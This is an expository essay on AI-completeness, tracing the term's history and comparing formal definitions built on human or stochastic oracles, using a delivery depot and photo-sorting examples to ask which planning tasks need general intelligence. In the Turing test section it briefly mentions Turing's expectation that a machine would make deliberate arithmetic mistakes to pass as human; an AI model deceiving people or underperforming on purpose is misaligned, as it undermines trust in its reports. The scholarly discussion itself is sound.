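# AI-completeness, and which planning and optimisation tasks need general intelligence

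## What it means to say that a task needs general intelligence

Computer scientists call a task *AI-complete* when they think that a machine able to do it would need, or would amount to, human-level general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a person or better. A specialised system, such as a chess program or a route planner, is software built or trained for one kind of task and cannot do others. People have mostly applied the term *AI-complete* to understanding language and interpreting images. It is less clear whether the term also fits managing resources, since software already does part of that work and people do the rest.

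*Planning* is finding a series of actions that achieves a goal, as when a builder decides the order in which to pour foundations, raise walls and lay pipes. *Optimisation* is finding the best solution by some stated measure, as when a courier looks for the shortest round through forty addresses. *Allocation* is dividing limited resources among competing uses, as when a hospital assigns its operating theatres to surgeons for the week. These categories overlap, and most real jobs involve more than one. The manager of a delivery depot allocates parcels to vans, optimises the routes, and plans the day so that the vans are back before the evening shift.

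### Where the term came from

LessWrong's *AI-complete*, a reference entry on an online forum, credits the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who modelled it on "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical theory of computation. It was in written use by 1987, when Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem in his doctoral thesis on computer models of daydreaming at the University of California, Los Angeles. His reason was that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would solve all the others.

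Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, asked what part AI programs could responsibly play in decisions about foreign affairs, and advised against using them in critical areas of national defence. The term "AI-complete" appears in a footnote about people having to rephrase ordinary texts before a program could parse them. Mallery wrote that processing natural language was AI-complete because a full solution would require a full solution to AI.

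The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond, added the term *AI-complete* in March 1991. By 1993 its entry defined such a problem as one whose solution requires creating a human-level intelligence or, more loosely, as one that is "just too hard". Stuart Shapiro gave the term its own section in the 1992 edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*. In a later revision of that article, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, he calls a research area AI-complete when solving its problem "is equivalent to solving the entire AI problem", by which he means producing a generally intelligent program.

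These writers were not all making the same claim, and the differences are easier to see with the original mathematical idea in hand.

### The model: NP-completeness

In complexity theory, the study of how much work computations take, a *problem* is a general question with blanks in it, and an *instance* is the same question with the blanks filled in. For example, "Given these parcels and these vans, will everything fit?" is a problem. One instance of it has six parcels, weighing 50, 40, 30, 30, 30 and 20 kg, and two vans that carry 100 kg each.

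Suppose the loader takes the heaviest parcels first and puts each into the first van with room. The 50 and the 40 go into one van, the three 30s go into the other, and the 20 fits in neither. But all six parcels fit if one van takes 50, 30 and 20 and the other takes 40, 30 and 30, which anyone can check with two additions. For several hundred parcels, finding such a loading may take enormously longer than checking it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check quickly.

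A *reduction* is a method that solves one problem by using a solver for another. For example, a program that loads parcels into vans can also be used to split a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum. The user enters each number as a parcel of that weight and specifies two vans, each with a capacity of half the total. The numbers can be split exactly when the parcels fit. This translation takes almost no time, so a fast loading program would also give a fast way to split numbers. Loading must therefore be at least as hard as splitting.

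A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in this way, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Parcel loading is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Theorists often replace the solver with an *oracle*, an imaginary component that immediately answers any instance of a problem, so that they can study what would follow from a solution without having one. Attempts to define AI-completeness formally also use oracles. Roman Yampolskiy's definition uses a *human oracle*, which answers any question that a human could answer. These attempts also adapt the theorists' vocabulary, calling a task *AI-hard* if it is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, whether or not humans can do it.

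The analogy is imperfect because a reduction connects two problems with definite instances and right answers, and understanding a language, unlike parcel loading, has neither. Shapiro observes that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so nobody can have them for a program.

### Necessity, sufficiency, and not knowing a simpler way

Saying that a task "needs general intelligence" may mean that no specialised system could do it, which is the *necessity claim*. Mallery's footnote and the main definition in the Jargon File both make this claim about language. The claim is very hard to support because it covers every possible program, including those nobody has written yet.

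The claim that a task needs general intelligence is also easy to confuse with the much safer claim that people need intelligence to do it, but how a person does a task is weak evidence about how a machine must do it. John McCarthy's memo *Artificial Intelligence for NAS study* (1988) described the field as the study of how to make machines perform tasks of kinds that "require intelligence in human beings". Long division is such a task, and a pocket calculator can do it. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence tests include feats of memory and arithmetic that people once took for hallmarks of the human mind but that are trivial for a computer, and that even chess largely reduces to brute-force search.

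The *sufficiency claim* is that any system able to do the task could be used to do every other task that humans can do. This claim is the closer analogue of NP-completeness, and Mueller's remark about daydreaming is an example of it. Shapiro argues that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could, and understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He also argues that the ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence, which is close to true by definition if "ultimate" means able to learn anything.

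Shapiro offers much less for problem solving and search, the area on his list nearest to planning and optimisation. He points out that any AI task may be seen as a search through possible solutions for the true or best one. But the fact that people can describe tasks this way gives no reason to think that a program which searches well through ways to load a van could search through anything else.

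Neither claim implies the other. Suppose that running a depot takes reading, bargaining, local knowledge and common sense, and that no specialised system could combine them. The necessity claim would then hold, but it wouldn't follow that the system running the depot could also prove theorems, or that anyone could restate a theorem as a depot problem and get a proof from the solution.

In the opposite case, the sufficiency claim is true and the necessity claim is false. NP-completeness shows how this could happen. A parcel-loading program is highly specialised, since it takes in weights and capacities and returns loadings, yet through reductions it could answer every question in NP. If all other human tasks could be reduced to one human task in the same way, a narrow program might still be able to do that task. General intelligence would then be easier to achieve than anyone expected, because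 it would take only the narrow program and a set of translators. A critic might reply that the program together with its translators is no longer specialised. That is fair, but the necessity claim concerns only what it takes to do the one task, and the narrow program would be enough for that.

The mathematics has the same gap. Completeness results don't show that parcel loading has no fast method. Most computer scientists believe it has none, but that is a separate belief about NP as a whole. Getting from sufficiency to necessity in AI would take a similar extra premise, that general intelligence has no easy shortcut.

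Shapiro's word "equivalent" appears to cover both claims, but his individual arguments don't always support both. He writes that knowledge representation and reasoning are necessary and sufficient for producing general intelligence. "Necessary" here means that a generally intelligent program would have to include them, not that they need general intelligence. Such a program would also have to include addition, which doesn't need general intelligence. He argues more cautiously that interpreting an image may need general intelligence if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough, so his conclusion about vision depends heavily on how broadly the word is taken.

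Often the speaker means neither claim, only that nobody yet knows a simpler way. According to LessWrong, people usually use the word like this, to convey that a problem is difficult in kind. The Jargon File entry supports only this weaker remark, because its evidence is that every attempt at vision and language as of 1993 had failed over the amount of context the tasks seemed to require. Such a remark describes what is known at the time, and one clever program can overturn it. Shapiro's example is SAINT, the first program to solve symbolic integration problems at the level of a first-year calculus student, which counted as AI at the time. Once commercial packages could do far more, many people stopped regarding such programs as AI, and Shapiro complains that in this way the field "is left with only its failures".

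### Closed and open tasks

For planning, the plausibility of the necessity claim depends on how much of the job someone has written down beforehand. The depot's loading problem can be written down in full. Parcel *i* weighs *w*ᵢ and van *j* can carry *C*ⱼ. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if parcel *i* goes into van *j* and 0 otherwise. Every parcel must go into exactly one van, so Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for each *i*. No van may be overweight, so Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *C*ⱼ for each *j*. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies both conditions and uses the fewest vans.

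Nothing outside those lines can affect the answer. This is a *closed task*, one whose possible actions, constraints and objective are all stated before the work starts. A *solver*, a program that searches for a plan or allocation satisfying such a statement, needs no information about what a parcel is.

McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, calls the circumstances of such a task a "bounded informatic situation". He uses an example from physics. Astronomers who calculate orbits from Newton's law of gravity have decided in advance to ignore the gas that escapes from a comet and the electromagnetic pull of the solar wind. If those effects turn out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. A situation can involve uncertainty and still be bounded, provided that the set of possibilities is fixed. For example, a depot model that gives each van a 2% chance of breaking down is bounded, because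 it already includes breakdowns as a possibility.

People mostly work in what McCarthy calls the "common sense informatic situation", where the known facts are incomplete and nothing limits in advance which facts are relevant. He illustrates it with an exam question about how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. But a student might drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. No list drawn up beforehand would contain everything a grader needs to know to judge such answers. Even applying the law of falling bodies requires ordinary knowledge about buildings and roofs.

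Keeping the same depot going is an *open task*, one in which any fact about the world may turn out to matter and part of the work is to find out which facts do. At seven one morning, the police have closed the main road, one driver hasn't arrived and isn't answering the phone, and a customer's note reads "round the side please, not like last time". It may matter that the diversion passes under a bridge too low for the tall van, that the missing driver took a set of keys home, or that last time somebody left the parcel in the rain. Or none of this may matter, and the main problem may be that two other drivers are about to run out of legal driving hours.

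Open tasks usually contain closed ones. Once somebody has established that there are three drivers, a new set of travel times and a height limit, a solver can take over. McCarthy wants the machine to set up this limited context itself, and to add facts to it later without starting again. He thinks that leaving this step to people redefines AI in a way that excludes human-level AI. A depot's owner may be content with that arrangement, but "software does our planning" can then be true of a firm where people still do all the open work by deciding what goes into the model.

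Mallery describes what happened in the 1980s when nobody did that part. The expert systems of the time, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules, worked where the relevant knowledge was complete, the subject was narrow and conditions barely changed. They failed abruptly outside those limits and could not detect when they had crossed them. In his example, automated stock-trading programs amplified price movements because they had only a formal theory of the market and lacked the common sense to recognise an exaggerated trend.

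All this makes open tasks the natural candidates for the necessity claim, but it doesn't establish the claim. McCarthy contends that a human-level system must be able to work in the common sense situation. It doesn't follow that every task set in that situation needs a human-level system. A fairly simple program could handle many unusual mornings at the depot by holding back any parcel it can't place and telephoning the customer. Whether that counts as doing the task depends on the standard of service required.

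### What counts as general intelligence

Whether a task needs general intelligence also depends on what general intelligence is. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, takes a system to have general intelligence if it can solve a wide range of problems "generally regarded to require human-level intelligence". This definition is serviceable as a research goal, but it is circular as a test of whether a task needs general intelligence, because one must already have an opinion about which tasks do. The list of such tasks also changes with opinion, as it did for arithmetic and chess. The definition also covers only "a wide range" of problems, whereas the sufficiency claim concerns everything humans can do.

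Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans. They define it as the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act on and get observations and rewards from. Their measure is a weighted average of the agent's performance over all environments a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. On this view intelligence comes in degrees, and Hutter regards any line between intelligent and unintelligent systems as arbitrary.

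The choice of definition matters for the depot. A system that copes with closed roads, missing drivers and cryptic notes already looks fairly general if we judge it by the range of human tasks it can do, because these are several different tasks. One real depot is only a single, very complicated environment in Legg and Hutter's average, so success there adds almost nothing to the score unless the same methods also work elsewhere. That score also has no threshold, so we can't say whether running the depot needs general intelligence until someone decides how high a score would count.

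## Definitions that measure problems against a human solver

Researchers who tried to make AI-completeness precise mostly left intelligence undefined and measured problems against a person instead. Under this approach, a problem belongs to AI if people can solve it, and its difficulty depends on how much human help a machine would still need. This avoids the argument over what general intelligence is, but it raises other questions, such as which person to use and how often that person has to be right.

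### Difficulty by agreement among researchers

The earliest of these definitions came from computer security. A CAPTCHA is a test that most people can pass and current programs can't, such as reading a distorted word to open an email account. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, wanted to prove that anyone who wrote a program to pass such a test would also have solved a recognised AI problem, so they had to define an AI problem.

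"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*). *S* is the set of instances, such as all the distorted images a CAPTCHA could show, *D* is the probability distribution from which instances are drawn, and *f* gives the right answer to each instance. A nonzero, though possibly tiny, fraction of people must be able to answer instances drawn from *D* correctly with a probability above a chosen level δ. A program solves the problem if it is right with probability at least δ and never takes longer than a time limit τ. The problem is *hard* if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find.

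The time limit applies only to programs. People may take as long as they like, even if they would have to live for hundreds of years to finish.

"Hard" here means roughly that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, which is the weakest meaning people give to "AI-complete". Von Ahn and colleagues settled for it because, they argue, nobody can prove that no program will pass a test that people pass. From a mechanistic point of view, the human brain is itself a program that passes it. So they copied cryptographers, who rely on expert agreement that factoring very large numbers is slow, and then prove that breaking a code would require fast factoring. Programs did later learn to read distorted text, and von Ahn and colleagues had already conceded that their assumption was shakier than the standard cryptographic ones, since many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

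The depot's parcel loading fits this definition well. The instances are lists of parcels and vans, *D* describes the loads that actually arrive, and *f* is yes if everything fits and no otherwise. If a solver solves those instances within the time limit, the problem isn't hard in this sense, even though it is NP-complete. The closed road and the missing driver fit the definition badly, because *f* must give one right answer for each instance, and nobody can specify a single right response to those disruptions.

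### Human effort and machine effort

Under von Ahn's definition, a program either solves a problem or doesn't, but in many jobs people and machines share the work. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed measuring how the work is divided, hoping to put progress on different AI problems on a common scale. Their model is a *human-assisted Turing machine*, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer, extended so that it can ask a person questions and use the replies. The complexity of a procedure is a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the person's effort and Φ_M is the machine's. Both normally grow with the size of the input.

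*Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, a University of Illinois description of Amir's project, gives the example of a person who can tell at a glance whether a picture of a chair makes sense or shows it hanging in mid-air. For another example, suppose a photographer has 1,000 pictures and wants to separate the ones with a certain quality from the rest. She knows the quality when she sees it but hasn't said what it is.

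The obvious procedure is to show her every picture and file each one according to her answer. She gives 1,000 answers and the machine does about 1,000 steps of fetching and filing, so the complexity is ⟨1,000, 1,000⟩.

Now suppose somebody guesses that she is picking out the pictures that are too dark. A program can measure the brightness of each picture and sort them from darkest to lightest, which takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons. If the guess is right, her answer changes at one place in the row. The program shows her the middle picture. If she calls it too dark, the change must come further along, so the program next shows her the middle of the lighter half, and so on. The change could be in any of 1,001 places, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find it because they can distinguish 1,024. The task now takes about ten answers from her and 10,000 steps from the machine, or ⟨10,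 10,000⟩. For *n* pictures, she gives about log₂ *n* answers instead of *n*, and the machine takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps instead of *n*.

Neither procedure uses both fewer of her answers and fewer machine steps, so choosing between them depends on how many machine steps one of her answers is worth. More importantly, the saving came entirely from the guess about brightness. If she was picking out the cheerful pictures instead, the second procedure would produce nonsense. The pair therefore measures a procedure, while the difficulty of the problem is set by the best possible procedure, which may still be unknown. A dispatcher who answers forty questions every morning may be supplying common sense that no program has, or she may be applying a single rule that nobody has written down.

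The simplest version of the model assumes that the person answers at once and is always right. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, describes how Shahaf and Amir relax these assumptions. The model represents a person as a set of *languages* *L*ᵢ, each containing all the inputs for which the correct answer to some yes-or-no question is yes. One variant adds a function *f*ᵢ for the time the person takes on each language. If the photographer needs three seconds per picture, the first procedure takes 50 minutes of her time and the second takes 30 seconds. Another variant adds a reward function *u*ᵢ, because people do better on tasks they are paid for.

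A third variant, which changes the comparison most, attaches a probability *p*ᵢ that the person is right. Suppose the photographer is right 90% of the time. Under the first procedure, she misfiles about 100 pictures. Under the second, she has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten answers right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one early mistake can misplace hundreds of pictures. If three people judge each picture and the majority decides, each decision is right about 97% of the time and all ten are right about 75% of the time. This takes 30 answers, and the percentages hold only if the three people make mistakes independently.

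Accounts of Shahaf and Amir's work differ on how it treats human error. *On the cost complexity of crowdsourcing* says they measure human effort by things like the number and size of the inputs people handle, and don't consider unreliable workers or the trade-off between cost and quality. That is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy's description of the probabilistic variant, although a model can allow for errors without giving a method for managing them.

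How much the machine has to send also depends on what the person remembers. If the person remembers the conversation, the machine sends each new sentence once, so a 100-sentence conversation takes 100 sentences. If the person forgets everything between questions, the machine has to send the whole history each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences.

### Requiring intelligence and sufficing for it

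Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, returned to the question of which problems need artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Yampolskiy's summary, they call a problem *AGI-bound* if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and *AGI-hard* if it is at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem. They describe all other problems as "non AGI-bound" and of no interest to AGI researchers.

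This separates two ideas that "AI-complete" tends to conflate, but it doesn't help much in classifying particular tasks. Calling a task "AGI-bound" means that it needs general intelligence, and showing that a particular task has this need is just as hard under the new label.

Yampolskiy defines AI problems as those that a human oracle can solve. The oracle takes in a string of symbols and returns another, and he offers two versions of it. *HumanBest* is a union of all human minds, so it can do anything that at least one person can do. *HumanAverage* gives the average decision of all human minds, or some other pooled answer where an average makes no sense.

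He then gives three definitions that use *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

- A problem is *AI-complete* if a human oracle can solve it and every AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time.
- A problem is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People need not be able to solve it themselves.
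- A problem is *AI-easy* if a machine could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

The class of AI-easy problems is broader than its name suggests. Adding two numbers is AI-easy, because the machine doesn't have to use the oracle. Every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy, because an oracle for that problem would solve it.

Yampolskiy's definition of AI-complete formalises the sufficiency claim, so proving that a planning task is AI-complete in his sense would not show that it is AGI-bound under Demasi's definition. Yampolskiy uses his definition to argue that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, is AI-complete.

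A human oracle that is a union of all minds works well when there is a right answer and somebody has it, but it is much less clear what it returns when people disagree. *Answering Queries using Humans, Algorithms and Databases*, about programs that hire people for small tasks, uses nearly the same example as the photographer's and warns that people may disagree about what a dark image is. HumanAverage would resolve the disagreement by pooling opinions, but the photographer wants her own opinion.

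Input length is also a problem, because polynomial time is defined for inputs of unlimited length and a real person can only read so much in a lifetime. If the oracle is limited in the same way, each AI problem has only finitely many instances, and a table could in principle hold all the answers. A conversion could then look up the answer to any yes-or-no question and output a parcel-loading instance already known to have that answer. Almost every yes-or-no problem that people can solve, however trivial, would count as AI-complete. To avoid this, the human oracle has to be an idealised person with endless time and patience, much like the solver in von Ahn's definition, who lives for centuries.

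### Counting questions

While theorists were refining these classes, businesses had begun paying many people online to do small jobs that programs did badly. Law and von Ahn, in *Human Computation*, describe the field that grew up around this practice as using human intelligence to solve computational problems that existing AI algorithms cannot. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014), in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, proposed a Human Oracle Model to measure how much human processing power a human computation system uses, and used it to compare several well-known systems.

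The natural unit for such comparisons is the query, a single question put to a person. Amarilli, Amsterdamer and Milo (2014) studied how to find items that often occur together when the information exists only in people's heads. They call the number of questions put to people the *crowd complexity*, and they separately measure the computation needed to choose those questions. In the photograph example, the second procedure has a crowd complexity of ten.

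Counting the queries a program makes to a person is useful for planning a budget, but it is a poor guide to how much intelligence a task needs. "Is this picture too dark?" and "What should we do about the depot this morning?" each count as one query, so a program could pass the entire job to a person in a single question and look extremely efficient. Counting the length of the question hardly helps, because the depot question is short. Counting the person's time works better, which is a good reason to keep Shahaf and Amir's time variant.

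### When the oracle is an AI system

*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar machine but replaces the person with an AI system. Wang first called it the AI-Oracle Turing Machine and soon renamed it the *Stochastic-Oracle Turing Machine*. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Wang, 2026) explains that the name changed because what counts as "AI" shifts over time, while "stochastic", meaning random, names the property that the mathematics uses.

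The machine *M* sends a query *q* to the oracle, which draws its response from a probability distribution that depends on *q*. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) gives a later version in which the distribution also depends on the original input and the exchange so far. *M* cannot produce such responses by itself.

A task is now (*X*, *Y*, *S*, *D*_X), where *X* is the set of possible inputs, *Y* is the set of possible outputs, and *D*_X gives how often each input occurs. *S* is now a score between 0 and 1 for each pair of input and output, whereas for von Ahn it was a set of instances. A score suits planning better than a single right answer does, since a sensible plan for the morning of the closed road might score 0.7 and a slightly better one 0.8. Somebody still has to supply the score, using a checking program, a marking scheme, another language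 model or human judges.

Language models read and write text in fragments called *tokens*. If each query token costs α and each response token costs β, a run costs α times the number of query tokens plus β times the number of response tokens. The *token complexity* of a task, κ_T(θ; α, β), is the lowest expected cost at which any such machine reaches an average score of at least θ.

Wang gives sample prices of $0.003 per thousand query tokens and $0.012 per thousand response tokens, so a call with 500 query tokens and 200 response tokens costs $0.0039. At that rate, an AI system could judge all 1,000 photographs for $3.90 and ten of them for about four cents. The brightness trick might be well worth programming if a person were paid to judge the photographs, but with the AI system it saves less than four dollars.

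Token prices can change which of two tasks counts as harder. Suppose one task takes 1,000 query tokens and 100 response tokens, and another takes 100 and 500. If all tokens cost 1, the first task costs 1,100 and the second 600. If response tokens cost 4 instead, the first costs 1,400 and the second 2,100. Wang proves that the order of tasks can reverse this way, so token complexity doesn't give a fixed ranking of problems.

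Errors from a large language model also behave differently from errors in a group of people. Wang defines a *bounded-error* oracle as one that answers every query correctly with probability at least ½ + η, for some fixed η > 0, and whose repeated answers are independent. A majority vote over *n* answers then has an error probability of at most e^(−2η²*n*). But Wang argues that large language models are not bounded-error oracles, because they are open-ended systems with no fixed criterion of correctness. Their mistakes on repeated calls may also be correlated. If the system stores its first response and returns it each time, asking again adds no information.

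One can test a particular model before relying on it, and Wang works out how much testing is needed to certify that the model meets a target reliability and isn't below some lower level. Reducing the permitted chance of a wrong verdict from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles the amount of testing, but halving the gap between the two reliability levels roughly quadruples it.

For AI-completeness, the larger change is that Wang's model no longer measures problems against a human. In Shahaf and Amir's model, the human's share of the work indicates what machines can't yet do by known methods. Both parties in Wang's model are machines, so the token cost indicates only how much one relies on the other. The oracle could be a specialised model that the depot's owner trained to read delivery notes. Heavy use of it would then be no evidence that the task needs general intelligence, nor would light use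 be evidence against this, since one short query may contain the whole difficulty. An AI oracle also can't identify the pictures the photographer wants until she gives it some indication of her preferences.

### Which person, which cases, and for how long

The choice of person matters a lot. A problem can belong to von Ahn's class even if only a handful of specialists can solve it. HumanBest combines the abilities of every specialist alive, so a machine that matched it would be far more capable than any individual. HumanAverage may be worse than a competent professional at professional work, since most people don't know how to schedule an operating theatre. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Such a person could probably learn to run a depot, but might take years to learn to schedule an airline's crews.

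Yampolskiy later questioned the human standard, arguing in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences, so a machine that matched them would not be one either. If "general" means able to succeed in any environment, that seems right, and an AI-complete task would not require general intelligence. The objection matters less if "general" has its ordinary meaning of human-level breadth.

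The definitions also differ over whether a solver must handle typical cases or all of them. Von Ahn's definition and Wang's both use an average over a distribution. If two mornings in a hundred at the depot are strange and δ is 0.95, a program can fail on every strange morning and still solve the problem. Yampolskiy's conversions have to work for every instance. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) set a still stricter standard for the system itself. They take human-level reasoning to mean always matching or exceeding human capability, so a system falls short if it fails on even one case that people can solve. The necessity claim is much more plausible for a program that must handle everything the depot's dispatchers could handle than for one that must get through an ordinary week.

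Some of these classifications can change over time. A problem stops being hard in von Ahn's sense once somebody publishes a program that solves it. In Yampolskiy's scheme, an AI-complete problem stays AI-complete after a machine solves it, just as parcel loading would remain NP-complete if somebody found a fast method. But if people learn to solve a new kind of problem, it joins the AI problems, and any task it can't be converted into is no longer AI-complete. This is partly why Yampolskiy lets computers help the human oracle only with converting formats, such as playing a video from a file of numbers. With unrestricted help, every improvement in software would raise the human standard too. Wang's measurements may go out of date soonest, because a provider can update a model at any time, and its quality on a given kind of query may then improve or worsen without warning.

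## Proving by reduction that a task is AI-complete

Proving that a task is AI-complete under Yampolskiy's definition means showing that people can do it and that every other problem people can solve converts into it in polynomial time. The second step looks hopeless, because nobody can list all the problems people can solve. Complexity theorists had the same difficulty with NP. They proved completeness directly for one problem and then reduced that problem to others, as Richard Karp did for 21 problems in 1972. Yampolskiy set out to do the same for AI, starting with the Turing test.

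### The Turing test

The Turing test measures whether a machine performs like a person, so people can pass it. That makes it an AI problem in Yampolskiy's sense.

Every other AI problem can be converted into the Turing test. The problem's input is a string of symbols, so the judge can type it as a question. For example, if the problem is to decide which of two customers' notes sounds angrier, the judge types both notes and asks for a comparison. A machine that passes the test has to reply as a person would, and that reply is the output. Preparing the question involves only copying text, so the conversion is well within polynomial time.

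The proof is short because a human oracle and a machine that passes the Turing test are defined in nearly the same way. Both take in any text and return what a person would reply. The NP-completeness of parcel loading is more informative, because most of the problems that reduce to it look nothing like a problem about weights and capacities.

A humanlike reply also isn't always correct. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) recall in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it wasn't human. Similarly, if the judge asks for an airline's crew schedule, the machine can reply that it has no idea, as most people would. The reduction therefore works only if the judge holds the machine to the standard of the oracle that defines the problems. If the problems include everything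 that HumanBest, the union of all human minds, can solve, the judge must fail anyone who can't schedule the crews, so hardly any real person would pass.

### Problems that inherit the result

Once Yampolskiy has one AI-complete problem, the Turing test, he can show that another problem is AI-complete by reducing the Turing test to it, without having to consider every AI problem. As a rule of thumb, he checks whether instances of the new problem can encode any question a judge might ask, and whether their solutions would answer that question.

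Question answering meets both conditions. A program turns each of the judge's remarks into a question, passes it to the question-answering solver and sends back the answer. The questions must be able to include what was said earlier, or the solver couldn't handle a remark like "And the other one?" Yampolskiy thought machines could already do the version of the task without that requirement. He had in mind IBM's Watson, which had performed remarkably well against human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A small change in how a problem is defined can therefore determine whether it counts as AI-complete.

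Speech understanding can be proved AI-complete by reducing question answering to it. Text-to-speech software reads each written question aloud to the speech solver. Yampolskiy notes that Shahaf and Amir also use this method.

Programming here means turning a description in ordinary language into working code. A solver for programming could pass the Turing test if, for each remark *S* by the judge, it were given the conversation so far and asked for a program that responds to *S* as an average person would. But people may not be able to complete every programming assignment, so Yampolskiy classes programming as AI-hard and not AI-complete. His example of such an assignment is "Write a program to pass Turing Test". Programs have since passed versions of the test, which weakens the example somewhat, but any other program that nobody can write would serve as well.

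Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that fully specifying the limits of human thought is AI-hard. Anyone who could do it would know which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers a person is likely to give, and could use this knowledge to pass the Turing test.

Chess fails Yampolskiy's check because a starting position can carry only limited information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, or about 30 characters of text at eight bits each. A move, given as the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches, carries at most about 12 bits.

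This argument falls short of a proof, since a reduction may use its solver many times and could spread a long question over many positions. A better argument is that a standard board has finitely many positions, so a fixed table of best moves could replace the chess oracle. A fixed table doesn't let polynomial-time machines solve any new problems, so chess could be AI-complete only if those machines could already solve every AI problem. If the board can be any size, the limit on information disappears and chess becomes provably very hard, but someone would still have to state a judge's question as a formal problem before a chess solver could help answer it.

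Yampolskiy offers no proof that any planning task is AI-complete. His list of about fifteen candidates includes commonsense planning, problem solving and foreign policy, all three taken from earlier work. Shahaf and Amir conjectured that commonsense planning was AI-complete, and Shapiro said that problem solving was. Yampolskiy cites Mallery for foreign policy, but Mallery's footnote was about processing language.

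### Asking the depot a question

The same method can be tried on the depot. In the open version of the task, an instance consists of the parcels, vans, drivers and any text that arrived overnight, including customers' notes. A solution is a plan for the day, including the order in which the vans leave.

Suppose a customer's note asks for her parcel to go on the first van if the answer to some question is yes, and on the last van if it is no. The question can be about anything. A planner that honours every feasible request has to work out the answer, and anyone who sees the plan can read it from there.

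The plan can reveal more than a yes or a no. Five vans can leave in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, so the order of departure carries log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, enough to specify any of the 95 characters on an ordinary English keyboard, counting the space. To get a longer answer, a program submits imaginary mornings to the planner one after another. Each note contains the question, the part of the answer obtained so far and a request for the next character. An answer of 200 characters takes 200 plans. With twenty vans, the order carries about 61 bits, or nine characters, so 23 plans are enough.

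The program that writes these notes only pastes text into a fixed template, so it runs in polynomial time. Planning for the open depot is therefore at least as hard as question answering, which makes it AI-hard. The planning task is also AI-complete if a plan only has to be as good as a competent dispatcher's, because people can then do it. If the plan must use the fewest possible vans, people will fail on large loads, and the task, like programming, is only AI-hard.

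The construction also depends on what counts as an acceptable plan. A real dispatcher would probably ignore the note and send the vans out in the usual order. If the owner accepts that plan, we learn nothing from the order of departure, and the reduction fails.

The reduction also fails for the closed version, whose instances contain only weights, capacities and travel times, because the loading doesn't depend on the answer to a question encoded in those numbers. For example, parcels of 8, 5, 12 and 16 kg spell HELP if each weight stands for a letter's place in the alphabet, and a longer list could spell out any question. But the solver treats the numbers as weights, so it finds that the parcels total 41 kg and fit into one van, whatever the letters mean.

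Some questions can be converted into parcel-loading problems. One example, discussed in Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), is whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols in a given formal system. This problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. A fast loading program that worked for every list of parcels would therefore also be a fast way to find proofs of reasonable length. The program still couldn't be used to decide which of two notes sounds angrier, because nobody has written down a rule for checking the answer.

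### When the conversion does all the work

The conversion program could make the closed version answer such questions by determining which note sounds angrier, or looking the answer up in a table, and then outputting parcels already known to fit or not to fit. This would be a cheat because the loading solver would contribute nothing to the answer.

Aaronson examines the same trick in an argument that some philosophers make about waterfalls. A waterfall turns initial states into final states. If we can label those states however we like, some labelling makes the waterfall compute good chess moves. Aaronson replies that anyone playing chess this way would need an efficient method for turning a chess position into a state of the water, and another for reading a move from the result. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't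 and that uses similar time and memory.

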